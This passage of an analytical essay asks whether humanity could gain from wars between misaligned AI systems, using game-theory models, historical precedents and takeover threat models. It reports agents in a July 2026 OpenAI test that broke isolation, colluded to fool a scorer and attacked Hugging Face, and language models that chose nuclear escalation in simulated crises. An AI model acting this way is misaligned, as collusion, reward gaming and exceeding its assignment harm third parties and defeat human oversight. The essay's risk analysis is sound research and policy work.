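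| Chance that each safeguard works | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

The pessimist in the first row and the optimist in the last give estimates that differ by a factor of nine for each safeguard and by a factor of more than 6,000 for doom. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's figures are unreasonable and the risk is significant, "for example at least 5%". They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of any power to make meaningful choices as doom. They do not count a world in which AIs govern but leave people free in their private lives, which belongs under "spared" in the gamble.

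Someone who weighs AI conflict against a unified order has in effect assumed that all four safeguards have failed. At even odds for each, that happens one time in sixteen. Starting a war today on that assumption may ruin the outcome in the other fifteen cases, where at least one safeguard would have held.

Expert forecasts also estimate the chance of disaster starting from the present, so they can't be put straight into the formula. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median probability of "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction" was 5%, and 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot or a great deal. An answer of 5% could mean a 6% chance of a takeover that is nearly always fatal, or a 50% chance of one that is fatal one time in ten. People would be far more desperate after a takeover in the first case than in the second. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times*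 columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Kraus calls that level of confidence premature, but says it is also too early for sceptics to declare victory.

Let *q* be the chance that people still prevent a takeover and keep control, and suppose that starting an AI war would eliminate that chance. Playing safe is then worth *q* + (1 − *q*)(*r*<sub>U</sub> + *s*·*a*<sub>U</sub>). With *r*<sub>U</sub> at 1% and *a*<sub>U</sub> at 40%, the unified order is worth 0.05, and conflict is better only if *q* is below about 1.6%. If people have no chance of recovery after a takeover and only a 5% chance of being spared, that threshold rises to about 6%. So a person can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what a unified order would do and still reject the gamble, as long as they think there is a modest chance of avoiding that order.

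Kraus's three unsettled questions are mostly about *q*. He doubts that anyone knows how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would make a takeover harder. Cheap AI systems could read the messages of more capable ones and flag signs of scheming. Each generation of AI might help researchers make the next one safer, although Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods tested on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first system strong enough to do so.

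Yudkowsky and Soares recommend a treaty rather than gambling on a war. Under it, governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. No such treaty exists as of October 2026. Other proposals would let people keep building AI as a tool and forbid only systems that combine general ability, autonomy and better-than-human intelligence.

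Cappelen and colleagues think a ban on AI would need decision-makers who believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that its risks outweigh its benefits, and who can act together. The last condition is hard to meet because each developer gets the rewards of going ahead and bears only part of the risk. Advanced chips are scarce and very difficult to make, which would help with enforcement. Accidents might produce agreement, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars more than a million, and governments have banned neither. The ban would also have to last much longer than any of these precedents.

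Cappelen and colleagues make an argument about accidents that resembles the gamble. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because of this, nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. Preventing a small disaster may therefore sometimes make a ban less likely. They conclude that AI safety researchers should also prepare to make good use of accidents that happen, but they do not suggest causing any. A war between misaligned AI systems would be an extreme warning, and it might leave nobody able to act on it.

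Oversight would give people more time, though perhaps not permanent safety. Even a 1% chance of disaster in each decade leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years, and Cappelen and colleagues expect dangerous periods to recur as new abilities outpace existing safety methods. People could still use the time to work on alignment or a treaty, or to bargain with the AIs. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AIs which people treat as partners may be more willing to live in peace with them, and Greenblatt thinks that impatient AIs would be more likely to accept a deal.

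Like the Italian banks' cuts to risky lending, these options exist only while people still control the systems, so the gamble is hard to time. While people can still influence powerful AI systems enough to set them against each other, *q* is unlikely to be as low as 1.6%, because they could use the same influence to restrict the systems or shut them down. Once *q* is that low, people may no longer be able to start the war.

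## How could people gain from a war between AI systems?

A war between AI systems could help people recover control in four ways. The AIs might weaken each other enough for people to take over again. Rivals might offer people something in return for help. The fighting might give people time or a warning while they could still act. Or an AI that wants roughly what people want might win.

### What each route requires

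People would start out weaker than the AIs, unlike the fisherman in Wu's proverb, who was stronger than the snipe and the clam before they began to fight. Suppose two AI systems each have a thousand times as much power as people, and a war destroys 99% of each system's power. Each is still ten times as strong as people, even if people lose nothing in the war. The AIs' exhaustion would help people only if the AIs lost nearly all their power and people did not.

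The damage would also have to last, because a single surviving copy of an AI system could start again if it had enough hardware to run on. People lived without advanced chips until recently, and the factories that make them are hard to rebuild, so the war that helped people most would destroy those factories and spare farms and hospitals. But the AIs would choose targets to hurt each other, and one obvious target is the electricity supply, which people need too.

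AIs would bid for human help only if people had something the AIs wanted and could not take. People might have this in an early war, while the AIs still depended on human workers. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* tells a story in which this kind of bargaining fails. Two colonising nations that hate each other both want the land of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation help against the other in exchange for protection. The help is useful, and the tribe asks for little in return. But the two nations talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and they share a history that the tribe knows nothing about. Each soon learns what the tribe has offered the other. They use the offers as bargaining chips in their own disputes, make each other better offers, and divide the land between them.

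The nations in the story are rivals with a treaty to negotiate, but they are not yet at war. If they were already fighting, they would meet less often and a guide would be worth more to them. So the story is a good argument against trying to start a war by intrigue, but a weaker one against profiting from a war that has already begun.

Even an AI that sincerely promises people a reward for their help might not deliver it. It needs the help before it wins, but most of the reward would come afterwards, when it no longer needs anyone. People could ask for the reward in advance, and they would most want a method for giving AI systems the right goals. *A Common-Sense Case* predicts that superintelligences will work out such a method for themselves, but notes that they could give people a convincing fake. Anyone who could tell the real method from the fake would hardly need an AI to provide it.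 People would do better to ask for something they could check, such as physical control of a power grid.

A war would give people time only if it started early, lasted a while and was visible. The single strike that A. Nobody imagines would meet none of these conditions. A war could instead shorten the time people have, because each AI would have reason to seize chips and factories before its rival did. Governments attacked by one AI might also hand more authority to another that promised to defend them.

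Each route fails if any of its conditions fails. For bidding to work, the war has to last, people need something to sell, the enemy must not make a better offer, and the winner has to pay. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the route succeeds about 6% of the time, close to the 5% chance of recovery that the break-even example assumed for AI conflict. If each has a 30% chance, the route succeeds less than 1% of the time.

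### If one of the AIs is on people's side

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support their preference for several AIs with a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If many AIs coexist, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so people will have powerful advocates. Even misaligned AIs might value people as coalition partners, much as small countries gain influence by joining alliances of larger ones.

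The thought experiment works best if the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%. But AI companies use similar training methods, and a flaw in those methods could leave every system misaligned. More varied AIs would reduce this danger, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that variety might make it harder to align them all with the same strategy.

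A war to the finish would also remove the advantage. Suppose ten equally strong AIs, one of them aligned, fight until only one is left. The aligned one has a 10% chance of surviving, the same as the chance of alignment with a single AI, and people also have to live through the war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that the extra constraints on aligned systems might make them slightly less capable, which would put the chance below 10%. Help from people might raise it again.

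If any AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, so does the AI that would rule alone if nobody started a war. Ruin without a war is therefore not certain, and the 10% chance is no reason to prefer war. The best case for wanting the leading AI to lose is when people have learned that it is misaligned and know less about its rivals. Its defeat would then replace a ruler known to be bad with one that might be aligned.

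Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that lasting conflict could make a single AI safer than several, but they give no figures. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a single AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, while several AIs have a 30% chance of leaving people in control if they keep the peace and a 2% chance if they never stop fighting. Several AIs are then the better choice only if the chance of lasting conflict is below about 71%.

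### A three-way duel

An old puzzle shows how a weak party can gain when stronger ones fight. Ann, Ben and Cal are in a three-way duel. Ann hits her target one time in three, Ben two times in three, and Cal every time. They take turns shooting in that order until only one is left.

Her best move is to miss on purpose. If she kills Ben, Cal kills her. If she kills Cal, Ben gets the next shot at her. If she misses, Ben has to shoot at Cal, because Cal would otherwise kill Ben, his more dangerous opponent.

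Ben kills Cal two times in three, and Ann then has the first shot in a duel with Ben. She wins at once with a chance of 1/3. If she misses (2/3) and Ben misses too (1/3), she is back where she started. Her chance *x* of winning that duel therefore satisfies *x* = 1/3 + (2/9)*x*, so *x* is 3/7. If Ben misses Cal in the first place, Cal kills Ben, and Ann gets one shot at Cal, which hits one time in three. Altogether her chance of surviving is

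2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or 39.7%.

Ben survives 38.1% of the time and Cal 22.2%, so the worst shot is the most likely to survive and the best shot the least likely. Ann's chance of surviving would have been 31.2% if she had aimed her first shot at Cal, and 26.5% if she had aimed it at Ben.

Small changes to the duel take most of this advantage away.

| Change to the duel | Ann's best chance |
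|---|---|
| No change | 39.7% |
| Every shot between Ben and Cal has a 50% chance of also killing Ann | 17.1% |
| Whoever survives the fight between Ben and Cal gets the next shot too | 11.1% |
| Ben and Cal agree to kill Ann first | 4.8% |
| Ann hits only one time in a hundred | 1.3% |

Stray shots lower Ann's chance and can also change her best choice. Once the risk from each one passes 57%, she should shoot at Cal instead of waiting, because another round of fighting is more dangerous to her than facing Ben.

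The last row is probably the closest to people's position in a war between superhuman AIs. As before, Ann holds her fire while Ben and Cal fight, then gets the first shot at the survivor, but now she almost always misses. Her original 39.7% chance is the average of her chances when she shoots first against Ben (43%) and against Cal (33%), weighted by how often she faces each. The fight removes one opponent and gives her the first shot at the other, but it doesn't improve her aim, so it helps her only as much as that shot does. People would likewise gain from an AI war only if they could still do something effective to the winner, such as cutting off its power, before it recovered.

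Ann might not know whether Ben and Cal have made a deal. If they have, waiting is fatal, and shooting at Cal gives her the 4.8% chance. If they haven't, waiting is better by 8.5 percentage points. She should wait unless she thinks a deal is more than 64% likely. So people have a reason to act early against AI systems if they expect them to collude, and to keep out of the way if they expect them to fight. Neither belief gives Ann a reason to start the fight herself, because Ben shoots at Cal without encouragement.

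The puzzle leaves out two possibilities. Ann can only win or die, whereas the winner of an AI war might spare people without giving them control. The rules also force Ben and Cal to fight until one is dead, but rival AI systems might stop fighting and divide whatever they were fighting over.

### Would the AI systems fight?

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war destroys things the two sides could have shared, rational opponents should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, and that war needs a special explanation. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this reasoning to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. It excludes much stronger systems, on the grounds that they would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The same reasoning works for two AI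 systems of similar strength.

Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning everything the two are fighting over, and the war would destroy 20% of it. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40%. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance at 70%, each expects 0.56 from the war, and no split can give both sides that much. When a war would destroy 20%, optimism rules out every deal only if the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

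But if the war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, even if each is certain of victory. This is bad news for anyone who hopes that the AIs will exhaust each other, because the more a war would ruin both of them, the more reason they have to avoid it.

AIs might also fail to settle because neither can trust the other to keep a promise. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year, because its rival is improving faster. The resources at stake are worth 1 each year, and a war now would destroy a fifth of them in both years. Attacking now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to the leader. The rival could offer to hand over everything this year, which is worth 1. But next year the rival could get 0.72 by fighting, so it would never leave the leader more than 0.28. Peace is therefore worth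 at most 1.28 to the leader, so it attacks. Goldstein adds that rivals may be able to keep bargaining through gradual changes in power, and that sudden jumps are more dangerous. AI systems have sometimes gained abilities suddenly.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both causes of war would be present between AIs. Each AI would know more about its own strength than about its rival's, and would have reason to bluff. A weaker AI would gain nothing by making concessions, because the stronger one would then have more resources and would still do better by attacking.

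If so, the AIs might well fight, but the war would probably be short. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI wins if it can prepare its attack in less time than its rival's lag and defence preparation time combined. If the attack takes about 6 days, the defence takes 3 and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader is nearly certain to win. If the attack takes 30 days and the rival is only 15 days behind, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%. An AI that knows these figures will attack in the first case and usually hold back in the second, as long as it would lose something by failing. The war most likely to start is therefore a quick one that gives people no time, and a long war would happen only if the attacker made a serious mistake.

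Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend several measures that would make the AIs more cautious, such as making a failed attack more harmful to the attacker and leaving each AI unsure whether it is ahead. Having more AIs would also encourage defence, since an attacker would have more rivals to defeat and more to fear. These measures favour the kind of armed peace that Wu wanted, and would make it harder to set the AIs against each other.

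A war between AI systems might end before either side was defeated. Goldstein discusses limited wars, in which each side fights to get better terms in a later settlement. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and its enemy gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have limited their wars by relying on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the ban on nuclear weapons. Goldstein doubts that people and AIs would share enough of these boundaries, since AIs may have no cities or civilians. Two AIs might have more in common. If they limited their war and then settled, people would live through the fighting and still end up under a unified order.

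### Would they join forces against people?

Superintelligent AIs might be able to remove both causes of war. According to *A Common-Sense Case*, they could inspect each other's code, which would make bluffing much harder. They could also merge into a joint successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals. None of them could break that agreement later, because each would have handed over all its power. In the example with equal odds and a war that destroys 20%, each AI expects 0.4 from fighting and could get 0.5 from an even merger.

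People could not join the treaty on the same terms. They don't know how to write down their own values formally and could not check whether the successor had them. The AIs would also have no reason to invite people, who would want a share.

*A Common-Sense Case* adds that good reasoners should come to think alike, so AIs might predict each other well enough to conspire without communicating. This idea is speculative, but the paper does not treat it as necessary, because powerful rivals have often cooperated against weaker people without any such ability. For example, oligarchs who fear each other still exploit the same population.

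A merger is vulnerable while the AIs are building the successor, because any of them could try to sabotage the work in its own favour. It also requires AIs that can state their own goals exactly and verify each other's, which today's systems cannot do. The gamble depends on AIs being strong enough to fight a serious war but not yet able to make a binding treaty. Such a period may exist, but nobody knows how long it would last. The more capable AIs become before they come into conflict, the less plausible it is that they would fight to exhaustion.

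A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* says it attacks a straw man. The commenter expects partly aligned AIs to form a coalition around people, since they share some concern for people. Thoroughly misaligned AIs would form a rival coalition out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War, which would probably have turned on each other if they had won. This argument assumes that a good number of AIs are partly aligned, and someone who believes that already has much less reason to be desperate.

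Another view is that future wars might set one mixture of people and AIs against another, rather than AIs against people, because people already belong to rival countries and companies and AI systems would have quarrels of their own. On this view, agents with different goals can live together peacefully under laws and institutions, and wars begin when those institutions break down. Human rivalries would also make it hard for people to act as a single bloc and sell their labour or help on agreed terms.

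If AI factions divided people between them, some people would be on Ben's side in the duel and others on Cal's, rather than in Ann's position. Each faction would then have a reason to keep its own people alive and working, which could protect them, but only as long as their help affected the outcome. The division would also make recovery harder to define. A victory for one faction might restore control only to its human members, and after the war the winning AI might need them no more than it needed the losers.

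### Agents that cooperated in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of AI models that work on a task by themselves). OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

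Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. They divided the work and made rules about who could change shared resources. Some agents recruited others, who took risks for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. METR found that over 90% of the agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

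The cooperation had limits. One agent proposed a kind of risky experiment but called off its own experiment when it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. Some agents overwrote each other's work or complained about broken agreements, and after a case of mistaken identity some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Even so, the agents organised large joint projects within about two days, though nobody had designed them to work together. This counts against any plan that relies on AI systems being unable to find or trust each other.

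It is much weaker evidence about AIs with different goals. The agents were copies of the same or similar models from one company, and METR describes those given impossible tasks as having a common objective. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation and published a summary under the same title, attributes most of the activity to a single internal model and roughly 5% to another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had nothing to divide, since a trick that fooled the scorer for one of them would have worked for many others, and the finder lost nothing by sharing it. If AIs were competing for chips, energy or control of the future, whatever one of them took would be lost to the rest.

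*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It tests whether competing language models choose to collude when some of them are offered a secret tool, openly described as unfair, that would help a pair of allies at the other players' expense. The study leaves for later work any test with people among the players, whom the AI agents might side with or gang up on, though that would be the most useful test for a gambler.

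*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) cites the OpenAI incidents as a sign that AI agents have a strong tendency to cooperate with agents like themselves, and argues that researchers need to separate the possible reasons. An agent might cooperate because it hardly distinguishes a similar agent from itself, because the two share a goal, or because the other is useful for now. If shared goals explain what happened in July, AIs with opposed goals might still fight each other. If usefulness explains it, they would cooperate until they had dealt with people and might fight afterwards, too late for people to benefit. If similarity is enough, AI systems from rival companies may already be similar enough to take each other's side, because they are trained by similar methods on much of the same text.

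## What does war between stronger powers do to the weaker people among them?

Powerful AI systems have never fought a war, so the nearest evidence on how people would fare in one comes from weaker peoples whose stronger neighbours fought each other. Some of these peoples regained their independence because of the fighting, but more lost land, lives or both. Those who gained usually had something their stronger neighbours needed.

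### Poland and the three empires

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in 1772, 1793 and 1795, until no Polish state was left. The three were often rivals elsewhere, but for most of the next century they cooperated to hold down the Poles. When Poles in the Russian part rebelled in 1863, Prussia agreed to let Russian troops chase them across its border. The Poles' position was much like that of people ruled by several AI systems that have made a deal to act as one. The Poles had almost no chance of regaining independence while the empires cooperated, although the empires let most of them live.

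The deal ended in 1914, when Russia went to war with Germany (which Prussia now led) and Austria-Hungary. Both sides then sought Polish help. Within weeks, Russia's commander promised the Poles self-government, and in 1916 Germany and Austria-Hungary proclaimed a Polish kingdom, mainly hoping to recruit soldiers. All three empires collapsed in 1917 and 1918, and a Polish state returned in November 1918, after 123 years.

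Poland's return to independence after the First World War is the most encouraging precedent for the gamble, but it depended on an unusual result, the defeat of all three empires that ruled the Poles. Germany defeated Russia, and then Britain, France and the United States defeated Germany and Austria-Hungary. The final winners had no claim to Polish land, and France wanted an ally on Germany's eastern side. If Russia or Germany had won, one power would have ruled the Poles instead of three. A war between misaligned AI systems would probably have no friendly outsiders to finish it, so people would need the AIs to ruin each other completely.

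The Poles were also able to wait for the empires to fall. In 1918 millions of them still spoke Polish and farmed Polish land, so they were ready to form a state. In the break-even test, *a*<sub>U</sub> had been close to 1 for more than a century. If a unified AI order killed people, they would gain nothing from its later collapse.

Even the war that led to Polish independence in 1918 killed more than 400,000 of the roughly 2 million Poles who served in the three empires' armies, often against each other.

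In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland again, and both invaded the next month. Less than two years later Germany attacked the Soviet Union, and the war between them was much worse for the Poles than their deal had been. Between 5 and 6 million of Poland's roughly 35 million citizens were dead by 1945, and most of them died after that attack. About 3 million of the dead were Jews whom the Germans murdered. The genocide was deliberate rather than a side effect of the fighting, but the Germans carried it out under cover of the war. Only Germany was defeated, which left Poland with a government that answered to Moscow until 1989.

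Poland, caught between the same neighbours both times, gained independence through one war and came under a new master through the next. Anyone who uses Poland as a reason to raise *r*<sub>C</sub> should count both wars.

### Bargaining between Britain and France

The Iroquois Confederacy, an alliance of Native American nations, lived between the French in Canada and the British colonies to the south. In 1701 it made peace with the French at Montreal and confirmed its friendship with the British at Albany. For about the next fifty years it stayed mostly neutral, trading with both sides and taking presents from both. Each empire treated the Iroquois carefully because it feared they would join the other. Other nations around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio valley bargained in similar ways.

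The Native nations' position depended on the rivalry between Britain and France, and it weakened as soon as Britain won. By 1760 Britain had conquered Canada, and France formally gave it up in 1763. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut the gifts of gunpowder and other goods that the nations relied on. In 1763 many of them went to war and captured most of the British forts in the west. Partly in response, the British government banned settlement west of the Appalachian mountains, but settlers kept coming. Some Native nations later sided with Britain against the American colonists, but when Britain made peace in 1783, it handed their land to the United States in a treaty that did not mention them.

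These nations did best during a long standoff, when neither empire was sure of winning and both wanted furs, guides and fighters. This supports Wu's preference for a lasting stalemate over a war fought until one side is defeated.

Helping one side can also get people killed before the war is over. In 1915 the Ottoman Empire was at war with Russia, and Armenians lived on both sides of the border. The Ottoman government claimed that its Armenian subjects would help the enemy, then deported and killed around a million of them, perhaps more. Most of the victims had made no deal with anyone. If some people offered to help one AI, an enemy AI might likewise target every human it could reach.

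### States that lie between rivals

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) uses statistics to estimate, across many states, how a state's circumstances affect its risk of disappearing. States caught between two rivals, known as buffer states, were significantly more likely to disappear than other states. This held after Fazal accounted for each state's power and whether it had allies.

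Fazal explains this as a problem of trust. Suppose a rival would lose 2 units by conquering the buffer, after counting the value of the land, and 6 if its enemy took it. The rival would rather leave the buffer alone, but if it thinks the enemy is more than one-third likely to seize the buffer, it does better to seize it first. The enemy faces the same choice. Both might want the buffer to survive and still destroy it, because neither can prove that it will leave the buffer alone.

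The same reasoning applies to power stations, ports and chip factories that people still run. An AI with no use for a power station may take or destroy it to keep its enemy from using it. People would then lose the station even though neither AI wanted to harm them.

A more recent study, *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), repeated the test on a wider group that includes territorial contenders, which control land and people without diplomatic recognition. It found strong support for the claim that buffer states are more likely to disappear. It found no support for the idea that territorial disputes explain both why some states are buffers and why they disappear. Buffer states lost more wars than other states, which partly explains why more of them disappeared.

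Strength gives states surprisingly little protection. Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, and Lemke, who also counted territorial contenders in *How States Die*, found none. This gives people some reason for hope, since weakness alone does not doom a state. But humans ran all of these states, and even the weakest was far closer in strength to its neighbours than people would be to superhuman AI.

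The buffer studies compare states that have rivals on both sides with states that don't, whereas the gamble is a choice between rivalry and conquest by a single power. Buffer states still governed themselves and had a great deal to lose from their neighbours' quarrels, while the Poles of 1914 had already lost their state and so had more to gain. People today are like the buffer states. If they started a war between AI systems while they still had some control, the evidence on buffers would describe their risks better than Poland's return in 1918.

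### A norm that protects weak states

Half of the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist, according to the publisher's description of Fazal's later book, *State Death*. After 1945, however, states almost stopped disappearing through conquest and occupation. Fazal and Lemke both connect this to a norm against eliminating countries. In a review of Lemke's book, Gleditsch writes that the norm seems to have protected territorial contenders even more than recognised states, and that Lemke's findings fit the idea of an international society with rules better than the idea that only power matters. Other factors, such as nuclear weapons, might also explain the change, but their effects are hard to separate from the norm's because they all began at about the same time.

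If rules protect the weak, people might hope that AI systems would keep some. Some people argue that AIs would want stable property rights, because a newer system could overtake any of them and they would not want to be robbed when that happened. AIs might therefore leave people's property alone, just as younger people do not vote to confiscate the savings of everyone over 80. But a war between AIs would mean those rules had broken down. Someone who made the property rights argument online added that they would fear for their own life in a war fought with robot armies.

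### How rivals divided Africa

In the early 1880s Europeans ruled only a small part of Africa, mostly near the coasts. By 1914 they ruled about nine-tenths of it, and only Ethiopia and Liberia were clearly independent. The European powers competed for the land but rarely fought each other over it. Fourteen governments met in Berlin in 1884–85 to agree on rules for making claims, and no African ruler took part. When French and British forces met at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, the two countries came close to war, but France withdrew and they agreed on a boundary the next year.

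An African ruler or a Native American leader might reasonably have expected to benefit from the rules and rivalries that kept Europeans in check, but would usually have been disappointed. The rivals made treaties with each other and left out the people who lived on the land. People who worry about AI have already made this comparison. *A Common-Sense Case*, for example, describes two colonising nations that divide a tribe's land.

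Ethiopia is a partial exception. It defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, using modern rifles bought from France, Russia and, before the two fell out, Italy itself. European rivalry helped, because some Europeans were glad to sell weapons to Italy's enemy. But Ethiopia also had a large army, a ruler who could command it and mountains that slowed the invaders. People facing superhuman AI could not expect to win a battle just because a rival AI had given them better weapons.

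In the First World War, British and German forces fought across East Africa for four years. The British side recruited about a million African porters, and close to 100,000 of them died, mostly of disease and exhaustion. After the war Britain and Belgium took over the German colony, so Africans there remained under colonial rule. African colonies did gain independence after the Second World War weakened the European powers, but that war came twenty years later, and the empires had not tried to kill the populations they governed.

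### Where the comparison breaks down

Human conquerors usually wanted workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In 1904 the Herero rebelled in German South West Africa, now Namibia, and General Lothar von Trotha ordered his men to shoot any Herero man they found. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had argued against destroying the Herero because the colony needed them as labourers and cattle herders. Berlin cancelled the order within months, but by then most of the Herero were dead or dying, and the army sent many of the survivors to labour camps. So a conqueror's need for labour offered only weak and brutal protection. An AI system whose machines could do all its work would lack that reason to spare people.

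Killing everyone was also very hard for human conquerors. They had too few soldiers, and people could hide, flee or fight back. A superhuman AI might have enough machines or well-designed diseases to overcome these obstacles. Human conquerors needed the same food, water and air as the people they conquered, so they could not poison a continent without harming themselves. An AI needs electricity, hardware and cooling, so it could darken the sky with soot and lose only some solar power, while people lost their harvests.

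All three differences make the historical record too optimistic about *a*<sub>C</sub>, and also about *a*<sub>U</sub>, since a unified order would not need human labour either. One difference might help people. Human rivals mostly fought over land where people lived, but AIs might care more about deserts, the sea floor or space, where they could fight away from people.

### How the fighting itself would kill people

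Two AI systems at war could kill most people even if neither had any interest in killing them. In one online debate about whether AIs would attack people, a participant thought AIs would have little reason to go out of their way to kill anyone who did not resist them, but could imagine large collateral damage if the AIs fought over resources.

Weapons are the most obvious danger. An AI attacking its enemy's computers could destroy a nearby city without aiming at it. Biological weapons would be useless against an enemy that has no body, so AIs that no longer needed people might not bother with them. But early in a war, an AI might still depend on human engineers and miners. This would give those people something to bargain with, and it would also give the AI's enemy a reason to kill them, because their deaths would hurt the AI.

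Damage to infrastructure can kill people who survive the weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft knocked out most of Iraq's electricity supply. Water pumps and sewage plants stopped, and disease spread. A war between AIs would probably cause the same kind of damage on a far larger scale. Cities also depend on electricity for refrigeration, medicine and food transport.

People can also die because one side takes what they need. In 1942 British officials in India feared a Japanese invasion of Bengal, so they removed rice from coastal districts and confiscated tens of thousands of boats to stop the Japanese from using them. A famine the following year killed between 2 and 3 million people. Historians disagree about how much the British policy contributed, because a cyclone, wartime inflation and bad government also played a part. Neither Britain nor Japan was trying to starve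 Bengalis. An AI at war might take fuel, fertiliser factories or farmland, to use them itself or to keep them from its enemy.

Suppose a unified order would have a 40% chance of sparing people, and the winner of an AI war would be just as likely to spare whoever was left. If people have a 70% chance of surviving the weapons, and then a 60% chance of surviving the hunger and disease that follow, their chance of surviving the war and being spared, *a*<sub>C</sub>, is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. That is close to the 15% assumed in the break-even example. The war can raise people's chance of being spared only if its winner is kinder than the unified order would have been, or still needs people when the war ends.

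The war might be much gentler than this. Wars between human groups have arguably become more restrained in some ways, since modern states at least have rules against massacring and enslaving an enemy's population. Perhaps AIs would fight by manoeuvre and hacking, and the loser would give up as soon as it saw that it was beaten. Such a war might destroy almost nothing, but it would leave the winner with all its own power and most of the loser's, so it would hardly help people recover control. People would be least likely to survive a war destructive enough to exhaust both AIs.

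### What a losing AI might do

An AI that expects to be deleted if it loses has its own reason to gamble for resurrection. As in Goemans and Fey's model, its enemy could add to the risk but not remove it. Suppose a cautious AI's actions give the result a spread (standard deviation) of 3, and its enemy's actions independently give it a spread of 4. The combined spread is 5, because the squares add up (9 + 16 = 25). If the cautious AI reduces its own contribution to zero, it still faces a spread of 4.

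Everyone, including people who are not fighting, therefore faces at least the level of risk that the most desperate side chooses. The risk also grows with the number of AIs, because more of them lose. Suppose five AIs fight until one is left, and each loser has a 20% chance of using a last-resort weapon that would kill nearly everyone. Four AIs lose, so the chance that at least one uses such a weapon is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59%.

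A losing AI's gamble could help people by accident. Its best last resort might be to destroy chip factories or data centres everywhere, which would weaken the winning AI more than it hurt farmers. But the losing AI would choose the gamble most likely to save itself, whether or not it helped people.

An AI that cares about people could make this problem worse. Threatening to kill people is pointless if the enemy doesn't care whether they die. If one of the warring AIs is aligned, its enemies can take people hostage to make it surrender, and a losing enemy might have little reason to hold back.

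### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

There is some experimental evidence on how AI models behave when they are losing, though only in games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

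Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended move and then chose its actual one. The options ranged in order from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the side with the more escalatory move gained territory. A large enough lead in territory won the game. To imitate accidents, the rules sometimes raised a nuclear move one to three levels above the model's choice and told only that model that the change was unintended.

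Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never went further than returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of moves.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when it was running out of time. Nine of the games had only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had to end after 12 to 20 turns, and the models knew this.

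| GPT-5.2 in Payne's games | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Typical highest step reached, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

In one of the games with a deadline, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of a disputed resource. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It noted that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", so it made a limited nuclear strike and won. A losing hockey coach makes the same calculation when he pulls his goalkeeper. Opponents who had learned to expect restraint were the least prepared for a desperate move. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost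 when GPT-5.2 threatened a full nuclear attack.

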